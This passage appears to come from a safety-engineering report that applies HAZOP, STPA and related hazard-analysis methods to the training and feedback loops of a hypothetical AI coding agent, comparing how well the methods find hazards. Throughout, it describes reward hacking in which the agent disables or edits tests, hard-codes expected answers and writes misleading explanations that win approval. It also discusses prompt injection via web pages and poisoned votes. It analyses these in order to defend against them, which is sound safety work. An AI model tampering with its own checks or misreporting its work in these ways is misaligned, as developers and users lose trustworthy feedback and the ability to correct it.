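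In *CV-HAZOP*, Zendel, Murschitz and colleagues (2015) studied computer vision, an observation channel in which a program extracts information from images. They followed that information from the light source through the air, off objects, into the camera and through the program. Pairing 52 parameters with 17 guide words gave them 884 combinations to consider, some with several meanings, and they produced 947 entries. For instance, "no" and "texture" describe a blank surface, on which a program comparing two camera images can't tell which points match.

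They then tested whether the entries described real problems. Experts used the list to mark difficult areas in three public collections of paired images, and the team ran six programs that estimate distance from such pairs. Error rates in the marked areas were 1.05 to 2.23 times those for the whole images. Boxes of similar size placed at random had about the same error rate as the whole images, so the size of the marked areas doesn't explain the difference. The result shows that the listed hazards are real, but not how many of them the experts would have found anyway, because no second group marked the images without the list.

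In that test, the correct distances for the street scenes came from a laser scanner, which was confused by many of the same things that confuse cameras, such as reflections and very dark materials. Correct distances were therefore often missing where the programs most needed checking. *Joint Camera and LiDAR Risk Analysis* (Zendel et al., 2023) later found that many of the risk factors for cameras are also associated with poorer laser data. Rewards have the same problem when a user approves a change because the tests passed, since the approval is then not an independent check.

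*A Hierarchical HAZOP-Like Safety Analysis for Learning-Enabled Systems* (Qi, Conmy and colleagues, 2022) extends HAZOP to the process that produces a trained model. It splits the system into three levels: the whole machine, the steps of developing its model, and the model's internal layers. At the middle level, labelling the training data is a node, and a wrong label is a deviation that lowers accuracy. Labels are the closest thing to a reward in this scheme, since they define what counts as correct during training. The case study, an underwater vehicle that finds its own dock, illustrates the method but doesn't compare the hazards it finds with those found by an ordinary HAZOP.

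Their new guide words include "perturbed", for data that an outside attacker has altered, and their worksheets list security threats beside hazards. HAZOP had touched on security before. The software version that Teikari describes includes protection against intrusion as a quality to examine, and Guiochet cites Srivatanakul's 2005 doctoral thesis at the University of York on security analysis with deviation techniques. "Perturbed" is a useful reminder, but it names a cause more than a deviation, and "other than" could lead to the same worksheet row. Neither word prompts analysts to consider that the model itself might gain from altered data.

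*A Risk Assessment Approach for Artificial Intelligence (AI) based Systems* (Chambers, 2025) proposed "misinterpretation", "overconfidence" and "drift". Chambers works at Britain's Health and Safety Executive, which funded the work but has not adopted it as policy. In the example worksheet, a driverless factory vehicle mistakes a reflective floor for open space. "Drift" covers performance that worsens over time, for instance because the surroundings change. Chambers recommends repeating the analysis when a trigger occurs, but warns that this can still miss risks that change over time. HAZOP has an advantage over a numerical fault tree here because its rows contain no failure rates that go out of date after each round of training. Its list of causes can still go out of date if the agent learns a new behaviour.

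HAZOP has so far been applied to AI agents only indirectly. *From nuclear safety to LLM security* (2025) includes it in a catalogue of strategies for systems built on language models. In *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions*, Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026) studied a case closer to the example agent, in which a hypothetical robotics company decides whether to let an AI coding agent write its product code, though the agent might secretly pursue its own aims. Their analysis centres on a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe to deploy, and on whether the decision-maker understands it. They designed tests of that understanding but had not yet tried them on anyone. Neither work applies the guide words to an agent's reward signal.

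### When the design intent is wrong

Qi and colleagues note that HAZOP assumes problems arise only from deviations from the design intent. Reward misspecification breaks this assumption. Suppose the agent writes a date converter that fails on 29 February, and no test tries that date. The tests run correctly and pass, and the runner sends a 1 on time. None of the sixteen rows applies because the stated intent has been met, yet a broken change has earned the reward. The fault tree did include this case, under tests that don't exercise the faulty part. In CoastRunners, too, the trainer could have received the game's score without error while the boat circled the lagoon.

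One reply is that the team wrote down the wrong intent and should have written that the trainer receives a 1 only if the ticket is resolved. Applying the guide word "more" then produces the deviation of a 1 for an unresolved ticket, and weak tests become one of its causes. This is a fair use of the method, since Primatech's definition of intent covers what designers want as well as what they require.

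The new intent is harder to check, though. Engineers can check a tank gauge against a second gauge, but no instrument measures whether a ticket is resolved. The action for this row would have to be something like paying engineers to review a random sample of rewarded changes, which is slow and catches only some of the errors.

The team also has to know what "resolved" includes, and two more standard guide words help with this. "Part of" suggests a converter that works only for the dates in the tests, and "as well as" suggests one that works but breaks something else. If the user needed time zones preserved, but this isn't in the ticket and no one on the team mentions it, the guide words are unlikely to reveal the omission.

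It seems best to write down both intents. A team that used only the broad one might put a disabled test and a weak test in the same row, although they need different repairs. The narrow intent, that the signal accurately reports the test results, leads to locked files and separate machines, while the broad one leads to better tests and audits.

### The number of rows and the people who fill them in

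The example agent has six channels, each with three properties, and applying seven guide words to each property gives 126 combinations. Dividing each channel into four steps, such as the repository, the runner, the log and the trainer, raises the total to 504. An attacker might cause two deviations at once, and there are 126,756 possible pairs. Teams can't examine that many, so they need to look separately for causes that affect several rows.

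A single-deviation study can still be manageable. Each of Guiochet's three robot studies took one analyst less than half a month, with experts checking the results. CV-HAZOP took nine experts a year, partly because at least three people covered each part of the system.

The number of rows is a poor guide to how much a study finds. Guiochet considered the three robot projects nearly equal in complexity, but a different analyst worked on each. For one factory robot, the analyst examined 1,694 deviations, made recommendations for 23 percent of them, and listed 21 hazards. For the other, the analyst examined 2,520 deviations and made recommendations for only 3 percent, but listed 28 hazards. The robots and tasks differed, so the analysts' habits can't explain all of the variation, but Guiochet says that a HAZOP's success depends greatly on the analyst's ability and on how the team works together.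 For the example agent, the team would need someone who knows how the trainer handles missing results, someone who runs the test machines, and a user who can say what a resolved ticket looks like.

Language models could fill in worksheet rows cheaply. *Can large language models automate the HAZOP process without human intervention?* (2026) tested several on process-safety worksheets, and the cheapest model cost about one cent per worksheet. Only 19 to 37 percent of the generated scenarios made sense, and the suggested safeguards were disproportionately procedural. Newer models may do better, but a team using them would still have to decide which rows to act on.

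## STPA for the loops that train and supervise an agent

STPA starts from the control loop, whereas a fault tree cannot contain a loop and a HAZOP worksheet follows a signal around one only once. The analyst draws what each controller controls and what information it gets back, then looks for commands that could cause harm and reasons a controller might give them.

### Accidents in which nothing breaks

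STPA grew out of STAMP (System-Theoretic Accident Model and Processes), Leveson's account of how accidents happen. In STAMP, an accident happens when controls don't keep a system's behaviour within limits, such as a minimum distance between aircraft. This can happen because a part breaks or because working parts were never designed to work together.

Leveson and Thomas give an example from the car ferries of Washington State. A rental company had fitted its cars with an anti-theft device that disabled any car that moved while its engine was off. Cars on a ferry move with their engines off, so the device disabled the rental cars. The ferry service stopped until tow trucks could remove them, even though the device and the ferries had both worked as designed.

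Another of their examples, from the University of Graz in Austria, is closer to the case of an AI agent. The pedals in a flight simulator kept breaking, although the same pedals lasted in real aircraft. A real aircraft's nose dips slightly as it comes to a stop, but the simulator's software did not reproduce the dip, so pilots braked harder and longer than they needed to. Stronger pedals might have lasted, but giving the pilots the missing feedback was the better repair.

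Leveson and Thomas also say that engineers can safely study parts separately only if each part behaves the same alone as it does in the system and there are no feedback loops between the parts. Training breaks both conditions. For example, an agent may leave the test settings alone at first, then edit them often after a month of training with a test runner that allows such edits.

STPA's proponents argue that it can find everything the older methods find, because a chain of failures is only one of the ways to lose control. The model does allow this, but a team with limited time may still overlook things, so comparative trials are better evidence of what STPA finds in practice.

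### How a control loop works

A controller sends control actions to a controlled process and gets feedback from it. The controller chooses its actions using a control algorithm, which is its decision rule, and a process model, which is its representation of the process's current state. Feedback keeps the process model up to date.

The handbook's main example is an automatic brake controller on an aircraft, which should brake after landing. Its process model includes whether the aircraft has landed, which the controller infers partly from wheel speed. On a wet runway, the wheels may slide without turning much. The process model then still has the aircraft in the air, so the controller doesn't brake, even though the sensors measured wheel speed correctly.

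A control structure combines such loops in one diagram. Controllers with more authority sit higher up, commands go down and feedback goes up. A component can both give and receive commands. An aircraft's automation, for instance, commands the brakes and takes commands from the flight crew. Each arrow means only that the command or feedback can be sent. Leveson and Thomas warn against assuming that commands will be followed or that feedback will be accurate.

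### The example agent as two loops

STPA has four steps: analysts define the purpose of the analysis, draw the control structure, identify unsafe control actions and build loss scenarios.

The purpose consists of the losses, the hazards and the constraints that would prevent the hazards. The example agent already has its two losses, and its two hazards need labels here:

- H1: a change that does not resolve its ticket earns a high reward.
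- H2: the agent works from false information about its task.

Analysts restate each hazard as a constraint that rules it out, so H1 becomes "a change that does not resolve its ticket must not earn a high reward". They also write a second constraint for when prevention fails. If such a change does earn a high reward, the developers must find out and undo its effect on the agent. Nothing in the example agent's design meets this second constraint, so the analysis finds a gap before anyone draws a diagram.

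The control structure has the developers at the top, the agent below them and the repository at the bottom. In the work loop, the agent controls the repository by editing files, running tests and submitting changes. In the training loop, the developers control the agent. Their main control action is "reinforce this behaviour", which their training program carries out by adjusting the agent's weights to make the behaviour more likely.

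| Part of the loop | Work loop | Training loop |
|---|---|---|
| Controller | The agent | The developers |
| Controlled process | The repository | The agent |
| Control actions | Edit files, run tests, submit a change | Reinforce this behaviour |
| Feedback | Test output (O1), repository files (O2) | Test reward (R1), approval reward (R2) |
| Other information | Web pages (O3), saved notes (O4) | The record of the agent's work |
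| Process model | What state the software is in | Which behaviour resolves tickets |
| Sensors | The test runner and file-reading tools | The test runner and the user |

The agent is therefore the controller in the work loop and the controlled process in the training loop. Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues (2026) draw a coding agent in the same two roles in *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk*. The user is a sensor here because the developers learn from the user's approval. A fuller diagram would also show the user as a controller, because the user's tickets are instructions to the agent.

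The test runner is a sensor in both loops, and its tests and settings are files in the repository, which the agent controls. The agent can therefore alter the instrument that measures it. On the diagram, this path runs from the agent down to the repository, then up through the test runner to the developers.

Leveson and Thomas recommend working out what feedback a controller needs from its responsibilities. The brake controller has to release and reapply the brakes in a skid, so it must know when the aircraft is skidding, so it needs the wheel speeds. The same reasoning for the developers gives this table:

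| Responsibility | What the developers need to know | Feedback they have |
|---|---|---|
| Reinforce behaviour that resolves tickets | Whether this ticket is resolved | None; tests and approvals stand in for it |
| Don't reinforce tampering with the tests | Whether the agent changed the tests or their settings | In the record of the work, but not in the reward |
| Don't reinforce misleading explanations | Whether the explanation matches the change | Only the approval of a user who may have been misled |

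The first row describes the misspecified reward. A HAZOP team that defined the intent narrowly, as an accurate test result, would have missed it. It appears here as missing feedback because the analyst started from the decisions the developers have to make rather than from the test runner's output.

### Four ways to misuse reinforcement

An unsafe control action is a control action that leads to a hazard in some context. Analysts record the controller, the action, whether the controller gives or withholds it, the context that makes this unsafe and the resulting hazard. STPA defines four forms of unsafe control action, and "reinforce this behaviour" can take all of them.

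| Form | Unsafe control action | Hazard |
|---|---|---|
| Missing | The developers don't reinforce the agent's behaviour when it has truthfully reported a faulty test | H3 |
| Given wrongly | The developers reinforce the agent's behaviour when its change doesn't resolve the ticket | H1, H3 |
| Mistimed | The developers reinforce the agent's behaviour before the user has had time to find out whether the change works | H1, H3 |
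| Wrong duration | The developers keep reinforcing a habit of asking questions after the questions have begun to replace edits | H3 |

The new hazard, H3, is that training has made the agent less likely to resolve tickets or to admit when it hasn't. Failing to reinforce an honest report doesn't give a bad change a high reward, so it fits neither of the original hazards. In such cases, Leveson and Thomas advise checking whether a hazard is missing from the list.

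Duration applies only to actions that continue over time. A single weight update has no meaningful duration, but a rule that rewards the same habit through many rounds of training does. Cursor's developers had a problem with duration when Composer began asking clarifying questions instead of making edits.

Analysts should also consider whether reinforcement is too small, too large or in the wrong direction. For example, an honest report of a faulty test may get some reinforcement, but far less than a hard-coded answer.

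Leveson and Thomas say that these four forms are a provably complete list of the ways a command can go wrong. Nobody has a complete list of the situations in which reinforcing an agent would be a mistake, so the analyst has to think of them.

The handbook has a useful rule that contexts should describe the true state of the process, not what the controller believes it to be. "The developers reinforce behaviour when they wrongly think the ticket is resolved" breaks this rule because it includes a cause, the developers' mistaken belief. The version in the table refers only to whether the change resolves the ticket, so it covers weak tests, disabled tests and careless users, which the analyst can separate later.

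The work loop has its own unsafe control actions. In one, the agent edits the test settings when its own change has made a test fail. This leads to H1 through the reward and to H2 through the test output that the agent reads next.

### Building loss scenarios

A loss scenario explains why a controller would give an unsafe control action, or why a safe one would fail to take effect. Following the 2018 handbook, analysts work backwards from the unsafe action through a long list of possible causes. Leveson and Thomas say the most common mistake is to list single factors such as "sensor failure", which hides how several factors can act together.

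Practitioners found the scenario-building step improvised compared with the one before it, so Thomas later set out a stricter procedure. *STPA Step 4 Building Formal Scenarios* (Thomas, 2024) introduces the procedure in a short tutorial, and *STPA Step 4 Building Scenarios* (Thomas, 2024) works through it in full in a longer set of slides. Analysts first write four general scenarios for each unsafe control action, one for each place in the loop where the problem could arise. They look for solutions to these before adding detail, then repeat the process using what they know about the design.

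These are the four scenarios for reinforcing a change that does not resolve its ticket:

| Location | General scenario | Example in which nothing breaks |
|---|---|---|
| Controller | The feedback correctly shows that the ticket is unresolved, but the developers reinforce the behaviour anyway | The tests fail, but the user's approval still earns 0.5 |
| Feedback | The ticket is unresolved, but the feedback doesn't show it | No test covers the part that is wrong |
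| Control path | The developers don't reinforce the behaviour, but the agent's weights change as if they had | The developers discard the ticket, but a second copy stays in the training data |
| Controlled process | The agent receives no reinforcement for the behaviour, but the behaviour becomes more common | Reinforcement for hard-coding on other tickets spreads to this kind |

The last row is plausible because Hillel and colleagues saw a similar effect, in which votes on coin-flip prompts made a model assert a falsehood in quite different contexts.

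For feedback problems, Thomas adds a way to find causes that involve no failure. The analyst assumes that the sensor worked, then asks what it must have received to produce the wrong reading. The Mars Polar Lander's leg sensors reported touchdown when they detected enough vibration. If they reported it in the air, something must have shaken the legs. Unfolding the legs could do that, and so could opening the parachute. The team could then have programmed the software to ignore touchdown signals until late in the descent, or to filter out brief ones.

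Thomas imagines a safety assessment of the lander that puts the chance of three touchdown sensors failing together at one in a billion. Even if that figure were correct, the lander would still have crashed, because the crash didn't involve a sensor failure.

Thomas reports that every trial of the new procedure, from nuclear power in 2016 to software at Google in 2024, found causes that earlier work had overlooked. These results are encouraging but not independent, because he took part in several of the trials and others were theses at MIT, where he works. The drawbacks he lists are that the procedure has more rules and takes longer to teach. He is unsure whether it also takes longer to carry out.

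### A pass for a change that doesn't work

The date converter from the earlier example fails on 29 February, but the test runner reports a pass, and the developers reinforce the behaviour that produced the converter.

Following Thomas, the analyst assumes that the test runner worked, which means it reports a pass when every test it runs succeeds. The analyst then asks how every test could succeed when the converter is wrong. There may be no test for 29 February, in which case the reward is misspecified. Or the agent may have cheated, either by changing the settings so that the test doesn't run or by writing code that recognises the test and returns the expected answer.

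The false pass also affects both loops. It reaches the agent as test output, and the agent may save a note that the converter handles all dates. On a later ticket it reads the note and doesn't check. Meanwhile the developers have made the behaviour more likely, so the next round of training contains more false passes, which look like further evidence that the behaviour resolves tickets.

### An approval based on the agent's own explanation

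The user is the sensor for the approval reward, so the analyst again assumes that the sensor worked, meaning that the user read carefully and gave an honest opinion. A user who did so and still approved a converter that doesn't work had most likely seen the agent's explanation and a statement that all tests passed.

Much of the approval reflects the agent's explanation of the change, but the developers treat it as information about the change itself. The handbook's causes of bad feedback include sensors that report "correct but misleading information", such as a wheel speed of zero when the wheels have locked and the aircraft is still moving. An honest approval can similarly mislead the developers about the change when the agent's explanation is persuasive.

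The statement about the tests came from the test runner, so two arrows that seemed to reach the developers separately share a source. This is the same common cause as in the fault tree, where an analyst could find it only by noticing that the same event belonged in two branches.

It would be better to give these users information that doesn't pass through the agent than to ask them to be more careful, which would probably do little because they were already careful. They could try the converter on dates they choose before approving it, or see the test runner's report directly. The second option is weaker because the report may be wrong.

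### A signal that arrives after the update

In this scenario, the user approves the converter on Monday, tries it on Thursday, finds the fault and withdraws the approval. The feedback is now correct, but it is three days late. If the developers retrain every five hours, as Cursor does, they have completed 14 updates by then. The first reinforced the faulty work, and the other 13 started from weights it had already changed.

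The developers could hold back each reward for three days, but the score would then apply to the behaviour of a version 14 updates old, and the current version might work quite differently. This would replace reinforcing too early with reinforcing too late, which is another form of the same unsafe control action. Alternatively, the developers could keep copies of old weights and restore one if they later discover a problem, though they would lose whatever else the agent had learned since.

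Holding back rewards only for changes that are hard to check quickly seems a reasonable compromise. It would still miss faults that take months to appear, and a converter that fails only on 29 February might not fail for years.

### Why a list of parts is less direct

An analyst could instead list the example agent's parts (the test runner, the rating form, the log, the training program and the model) and ask how each might fail. The analyst would find a crashed test runner and a lost rating. The weak test would be harder to find because the runner runs it correctly. The analyst might miss the late signal entirely, since the signal can arrive late even when the user, the log and the training program each work correctly.

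An analyst using STPA reaches these points sooner by starting with a decision, in this case whether to reinforce a behaviour. The analyst asks what the decision-maker needs to know to make it safely and where that information comes from. Each answer leads back along a feedback path to a test, a user or a clock. The test runner, which a parts list would show only once, appears in both loops of the control structure, so the analyst has a reason to consider how one false pass affects each loop.

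The advantage depends on what the diagram includes. If the analyst draws the test reward as an arrow from the test runner and forgets that the agent can edit the tests, the diagram will not show that route for tampering. Leveson and Thomas encourage analysts to begin with simple diagrams and add sensors later, when they build scenarios. For this agent it seems wiser to include the sensors from the start, because the most important thing about them is who can change them.

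### Whether the agent gains from false feedback

The handbook lists many reasons feedback might be wrong, including lost messages, delays, inaccurate sensors and sensors that measure the wrong thing. It also suggests asking how an adversary could interfere, but not whether the controlled process would gain by falsifying its own feedback. Engineers had little reason to include that question, because brakes, for example, gain nothing from a false wheel speed.

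The example agent earns at most 0.5 if it reports a failing test honestly and leaves the test alone, and 1.5 if it disables the test and the user still approves. A test runner that crashes and logs a pass would give the agent the same extra point, but the agent did not cause the crash, so the reward would do little to change its behavior. An STPA worksheet could list the disabled test and the crash side by side as causes of a false pass, but only the disabled test is likely to become more common with training.

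STPA is a worst-case method, so the analyst should list the disabled test as a cause whether or not the agent has anything to gain from it. But a list of causes doesn't help the developers decide which one to fix first, and it doesn't show that their own control action is making one of them more frequent.

An analyst could still reach the training loop by starting from the work loop, where the agent is a controller. Thomas's list of reasons for unsafe controller behaviour includes the controller's responsibilities, the end states it tries to bring about, and he notes that some controllers develop and change these themselves. When considering why the agent would edit the test settings, the analyst might conclude that similar edits had earned rewards before. But that cause lies in the training loop, and the procedure includes no instruction to look there.

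In the STPA handbook, Leveson and Thomas distinguish control from influence by defining control as involving decisions made to achieve a goal. A high temperature reading may cause a controller to switch on a fan, but the reading is still feedback. They add that drawing an arrow the wrong way round seldom affects the results, but in the training loop it might. An analyst who drew the test result as the agent's control action on the developers would have to ask why the agent would send a false one, while drawing it as feedback would lead the analyst to ask how the signal went wrong.

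A simple addition would be to ask, for each feedback arrow, which false reading would earn the controlled process more reinforcement and whether the process can produce that reading. Causal influence diagrams offer a formal way to answer this.

### STPA-Sec and deliberate corruption

STPA-Sec adapts STPA for security. Young and Leveson (2013), in *Systems thinking for safety and security*, shifted the focus of security analysis from the attacker to the system structure that lets an attack succeed. The steps are nearly the same as in ordinary STPA, but analysts look for vulnerable states as well as accidental hazards, and they add deliberate acts to the loss scenarios. The 2018 handbook reduces these additions to asking, at each point in the loop, how an adversary could inject, fake, alter, intercept or read the signal.

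For the example agent, the question leads to known attacks. An outsider could corrupt the approval reward by voting for bad answers, as in the experiments of Hillel and colleagues. A web page could contain instructions for the agent to save a false note. In both cases the analyst can plan a defence without knowing who the attacker is or what they want.

*Data-Flow-Based Extension of the System-Theoretic Process Analysis for Security (STPA-Sec)* (Yu, Wagner and Luo, 2020) collects several gaps that other researchers have found in STPA-Sec. Schmittner, Ma and Puschner reported that the method gives little guidance on deliberate scenarios, leaves out data exchanges with no direct link to the control of the process, and does not cover confidentiality. All three gaps matter for the example agent. If the expected test answers are not kept confidential, for example, the agent can read them and hard-code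 them.

Yu and colleagues proposed diagramming the movement of data between functions, instead of the commands and feedback that STPA-Sec diagrams. They tried both methods on a system that unlocks a car with a smartphone. Every loss scenario from STPA-Sec had a counterpart in the data-flow analysis, which also found others, such as an attacker tying up a computer so that data arrives too late. The same people carried out both analyses, which they acknowledge may have affected the comparison. They recommend the data-flow version when the main goal is to protect data, and STPA-Sec when it is to keep a service working properly.

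The two-loop model has this kind of gap. It shows web pages and saved notes entering the work loop as separate sources of information, with no arrow between them. In practice, text from a web page can end up in a note, and the agent may read that note weeks later while working on an unrelated ticket. A data-flow diagram would include that path.

Treating the agent itself as the adversary would at least put deliberate falsification on the analyst's list, and some of the resulting defences would be sound. Yu and colleagues compare controlling vulnerabilities to strengthening a castle's walls without worrying about who the enemy is, and removing the agent's access to the test settings is a defence of that kind. But the agent has to write code and explain it, so no defence of this kind can keep it away from everything that affects its reward.

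A trained agent also differs from an outside attacker because the developers' own reward shapes what it tends to do, whereas STPA-Sec analysts take an attacker's aims as given. If the developers raised the reward for approval from 0.5 to 2, the agent would gain four times as much from a misleading explanation that wins approval, but a worksheet describing a hostile agent would stay the same.

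## How well the industrial methods have found hazards

STPA's developers claim that it finds everything the older methods find, and they cite trials as well as theory. *STPA Primer* refers to real projects and experimental comparisons, and Leveson and Thomas wrote in their 2018 handbook that the claim had held in every comparison. Heikkilä, Malm and colleagues (2023), in *Hazard Analysis of an Autonomous Container Handling System*, point out that the handbook gives no direct references for this. Most published comparisons are small, and people who helped develop STPA carried out several of those that favour it most.

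### Failure mode and effects analysis

Many of the comparisons involve failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA), which Teikari dates to the 1950s. The analyst lists the parts of a system, writes down each way a part could fail, and works out what each failure would do to the whole. FMEA works in the opposite direction to a fault tree. Because it considers one failure at a time, it can miss accidents that happen only when two failures combine.

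Analysts often rank the failures by a risk priority number (RPN). Sulaman, Beer and colleagues (2017), in *Comparison of the FMEA and STPA safety analysis methods*, scored three factors from 1 to 5 and multiplied them:

$$\text{RPN} = \text{severity} \times \text{occurrence} \times \text{difficulty of detection}$$

Sulaman and colleagues studied a system that brakes a car automatically when a collision seems likely. A failure to hand braking back to the driver scored 5 × 4 × 4 = 80. An attacker impersonating one of the car's sensors scored only 5 × 1 × 3 = 15, because such an attack seemed very unlikely. The researchers give the score of 15 as an example of a misleading score.

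The occurrence score is a particular problem for an agent that is still training. Suppose the example agent's developers give "the agent disables a failing test" a 1 for occurrence. If training then makes the behaviour common, the score should be 5, which makes the RPN five times as high, although nobody has changed any part of the system.

### An experiment with students

Abdulkhaleq and Wagner compared fault trees, FMEA and STPA in a controlled experiment at the University of Stuttgart. They divided 21 students into three groups of seven. Each group used every method once, each time on a different system: a train door controller, a car's anti-lock brakes, and the system that warns pilots of nearby aircraft. For each task, the group had two hours of training in the method and then two hours to list safety requirements for the software.

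| | Fault trees | FMEA | STPA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean recall | 0.231 | 0.326 | 0.443 |
| Mean share of requirement types found | 0.40 | 0.63 | 0.70 |
| Mean time in minutes | 88 | 94 | 116 |

The differences in recall were statistically significant, but recall normally means the share of all true items that a search finds. Abdulkhaleq and Wagner instead divided the number of requirements found with one method by the total found across all three, so requirements that every group missed did not lower any group's score.

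The three recall figures also add up to exactly 1. The sum would be higher if two methods had found the same requirement and the total had counted it once. So either no two groups wrote down the same requirement for the same system, which is unlikely for a train door, or the total included duplicates. The figures are therefore best read as each method's share of all the requirements the students wrote. A group could have raised its score by splitting one requirement into two.

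Abdulkhaleq and Wagner conclude that STPA is more thorough but takes longer. The STPA groups used nearly all of their 120 minutes, so they may have stopped because time ran out. Even so, STPA had slightly higher recall per minute (0.0038) than FMEA (0.0035) and fault trees (0.0026).

Each mean is based on only three lists. The scheme for classifying requirements came partly from Leveson's own catalogue of control flaws, which may have helped STPA on that measure. The research group also had some stake in the method, since one of the three people who piloted the experiment was developing software for STPA. But familiarity can't explain STPA's lead, because only five students had studied safety analysis before, and they had learned fault trees or FMEA.

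### Comparisons on more realistic designs

Students with two hours and a paper template may not work like engineers with a real design. Several researchers have applied STPA to systems that had already been analysed, or have had two people analyse the same system separately. Teikari and Sulaman et al. describe some of these studies. A more recent example is Aantjes's master's thesis, *System reliability analysis of interactions between ETCS, train drivers and dispatchers* (2022), written with ProRail, which runs the Dutch rail network. The European Train Control System (ETCS) shows drivers their signals on a screen in the cab.

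| System | Compared with | Who applied STPA | Reported result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft wheel brakes | ARP 4761, an aerospace procedure that includes fault trees and FMEA | Leveson and colleagues | STPA added hazards involving software, people and operations |
| Japanese cargo spacecraft | Fault trees | Ishimatsu, Leveson and colleagues, with Japan's space agency | STPA found every cause in the fault trees, and others such as delayed feedback |
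| Procedure for aircraft changing altitude over oceans | Official analysis using fault trees | Fleming and colleagues, who worked with Leveson | STPA added 19 safety requirements |
| Shutdown system at the Darlington nuclear plant | FMEA | Song, a master's student in Canada | STPA found more hazards, none of them particularly significant |
| Joining two trains under ETCS | FMEA with a ranking by severity | Aantjes | 70 loss scenarios from STPA, 4 issues from FMEA |
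| Automatic braking in cars | FMEA | Sulaman and colleagues | Similar results, with some hazards found by only one method |
| Driverless container carriers | HAZOP | Heikkilä and colleagues | Mostly the same scenarios |

STPA's developers ran the comparisons in the top three rows. The other four seem to be independent of them, and three of those show little or no advantage for STPA. The rail study is the exception, but 70 against 4 exaggerates the difference because the two numbers count different things. Aantjes identified 27 unsafe control actions and wrote several scenarios for many of them, whereas one FMEA issue might cover a whole group of scenarios. The kinds of problem found are more informative than the counts. The STPA results included missing feedback, mistaken beliefs about the state of the trains, and flaws in the procedure itself.

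In most of these cases the other analysis already existed when the STPA work began, and no new team repeated it with the old method. A second team might have found more hazards with any method. Caseley, Guerra and Froome, in *Measuring Hazard Identification*, compared the hazard lists of two contractors competing for the same British defence project. Halfway through, one contractor had 45 hazards and the other 33, but only 22 were on both lists. Some of the gap came from differences between their designs, but both teams had used HAZOP with checklists. If one of them had been trying a new method, the extra hazards it found would have looked like evidence for that method.

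The study of automatic braking avoids part of this problem because the person who did the FMEA had not reviewed the STPA results. STPA found 22 hazards and FMEA found 21. Eleven of the STPA hazards had no counterpart in the FMEA results, and eight of the FMEA hazards had none in the STPA results. (A diagram in the paper shows nine hazards found only by STPA, not eleven, apparently because some STPA hazards matched two FMEA entries.) STPA gave more detailed causes, especially for lost or delayed messages, but FMEA did equally well on software errors, where STPA is supposed to have an advantage.

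One of the eight hazards that the FMEA found and the STPA analysis missed was an attacker posing as a measuring device, which is a corrupted observation channel. Each method had only one analyst, so the result may reflect differences between the two people more than differences between the methods. It is still a counterexample to the claim that STPA has always found everything the other methods found, and it was published before the handbook.

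Heikkilä and colleagues work at VTT, a Finnish research centre, and had no obvious stake in either method. Three researchers applied STPA and two applied HAZOP to carriers that share a port's roads with lorries and people on foot. The teams agreed on a description of the system beforehand, took about the same time, and found mostly the same scenarios, perhaps because both methods include "late" and "wrong order". Heikkilä and colleagues noted that HAZOP relies on the design intent, and that a HAZOP team may overlook whether a controller gets confirmation that its command took effect. Analysts using STPA check for this feedback, but they need more training to use the method.

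*A comparison of hazard analysis methods capability for safety requirements generation* also favoured STPA, this time over functional hazard analysis, in which analysts consider what would happen if each function of a system went wrong.

### The nuclear industry's trials

The Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI), which does research for electricity companies, compared several methods, including fault trees, HAZOP, FMEA and STPA, on a real reactor design. Teikari, citing *STPA Primer*, reports that only STPA led to the scenario of an accident that had happened at a plant of that design, and that the analysts had not known about the accident. This is a better test than most because it compares the methods' results with a real event rather than with another analyst's list. But it covers a single accident, and the account comes from STPA's developers.

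Williams and Clark (2019) report in *Using Systems Theoretic Perspectives for Risk-Informed Cyber Hazard Analysis* that EPRI's sponsored research found no single method, including STPA, adequate for digital control systems. Their employer, Sandia National Laboratories, then developed a combined method in which unsafe control actions from STPA become events in a fault tree. They tried it on an invented but realistic system that supplies water to a reactor's steam generators.

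The ordinary fault tree had 36 cut sets, all involving only broken hardware. The combined tree had those 36, another 120 that mixed broken hardware with unsafe control actions, and 100 that involved unsafe control actions alone, for a total of 256. Adding events to a tree usually increases the number of combinations, so the larger total isn't evidence of seven times as many real dangers. Eight of the 18 digital components appeared in no cut set for the loss of the water supply, which is a more useful result because the plant could concentrate its protection on the other ten.

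For the example agent, the same combination would add "the developers reinforce a change that doesn't work" to a fault tree, alongside a crashed test runner. The loop that had to be cut to build the tree would still be missing. Williams and Clark also leave the combined cut sets without probabilities, which is what Teikari advises for software.

### How far analysts agree

A method that depends heavily on who uses it is hard to judge from one analyst's results. Hulme, Stanton and colleagues (2022), in *Testing the reliability and validity of risk assessment methods*, had people each apply one of three methods on two occasions. They measured reliability by how closely each person's two analyses agreed, and validity by how closely the results matched a benchmark. STPA users identified the most risks. But reliability and validity were weak to moderate for all three methods, and the differences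 between methods were not statistically significant.

The other two methods were EAST-BL, which looks for broken links in networks of tasks and information, and Net-HARMS, which looks for risks in tasks and for new risks that arise when they interact. The study did not include fault trees or HAZOP, so it is no reason to prefer them to STPA. It does weaken any argument based on how many risks a method lists.

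In Dallat, Salmon and Goode, in *Testing the validity of the Networked Hazard Analysis and Risk Management System*, individual users of Net-HARMS did poorly against an expert analysis, but their pooled results did much better. Suppose each analyst has a 40 percent chance of spotting a hazard. If five of them work independently, the chance that at least one spots it is

$$1 - 0.6^5 \approx 0.92$$

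The 40 percent figure is invented, and it is probably too optimistic to assume that analysts find hazards independently of one another. Analysts who learned from the same textbook will tend to miss the same hazards, much as the example agent's tests and its user can both accept the same persuasive error. Pooling their findings should therefore help most when the analysts have different backgrounds.

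Dallat and Salmon wrote the benchmark for that study themselves. Experts who reviewed the "false alarms", meaning risks that participants listed but that weren't in the benchmark, judged that some might be real. An analyst can therefore lose marks for identifying a real risk that is missing from the benchmark.

In *Testing the reliability of accident analysis methods*, Hulme, Stanton and colleagues (2024) had 30 expert analysts each use one of three methods to explain accidents that had already happened. The analysts' agreement about the causes was again weak to moderate. It was significantly higher among users of CAST, which applies the same theory as STPA to past accidents, than among users of the other two methods. More structure may help analysts agree, though they can still agree on a wrong answer.

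### Google's pilot and an outage it might have prevented

Google has used STPA on purely software systems, so its experience is especially relevant to the example agent. In a pilot that Falzone and Thomas described in 2021, two engineers worked part-time for five months and found several defects. Fixing these earlier would probably have prevented at least four major incidents, though that estimate relies on hindsight and Thomas co-wrote the STPA handbook.

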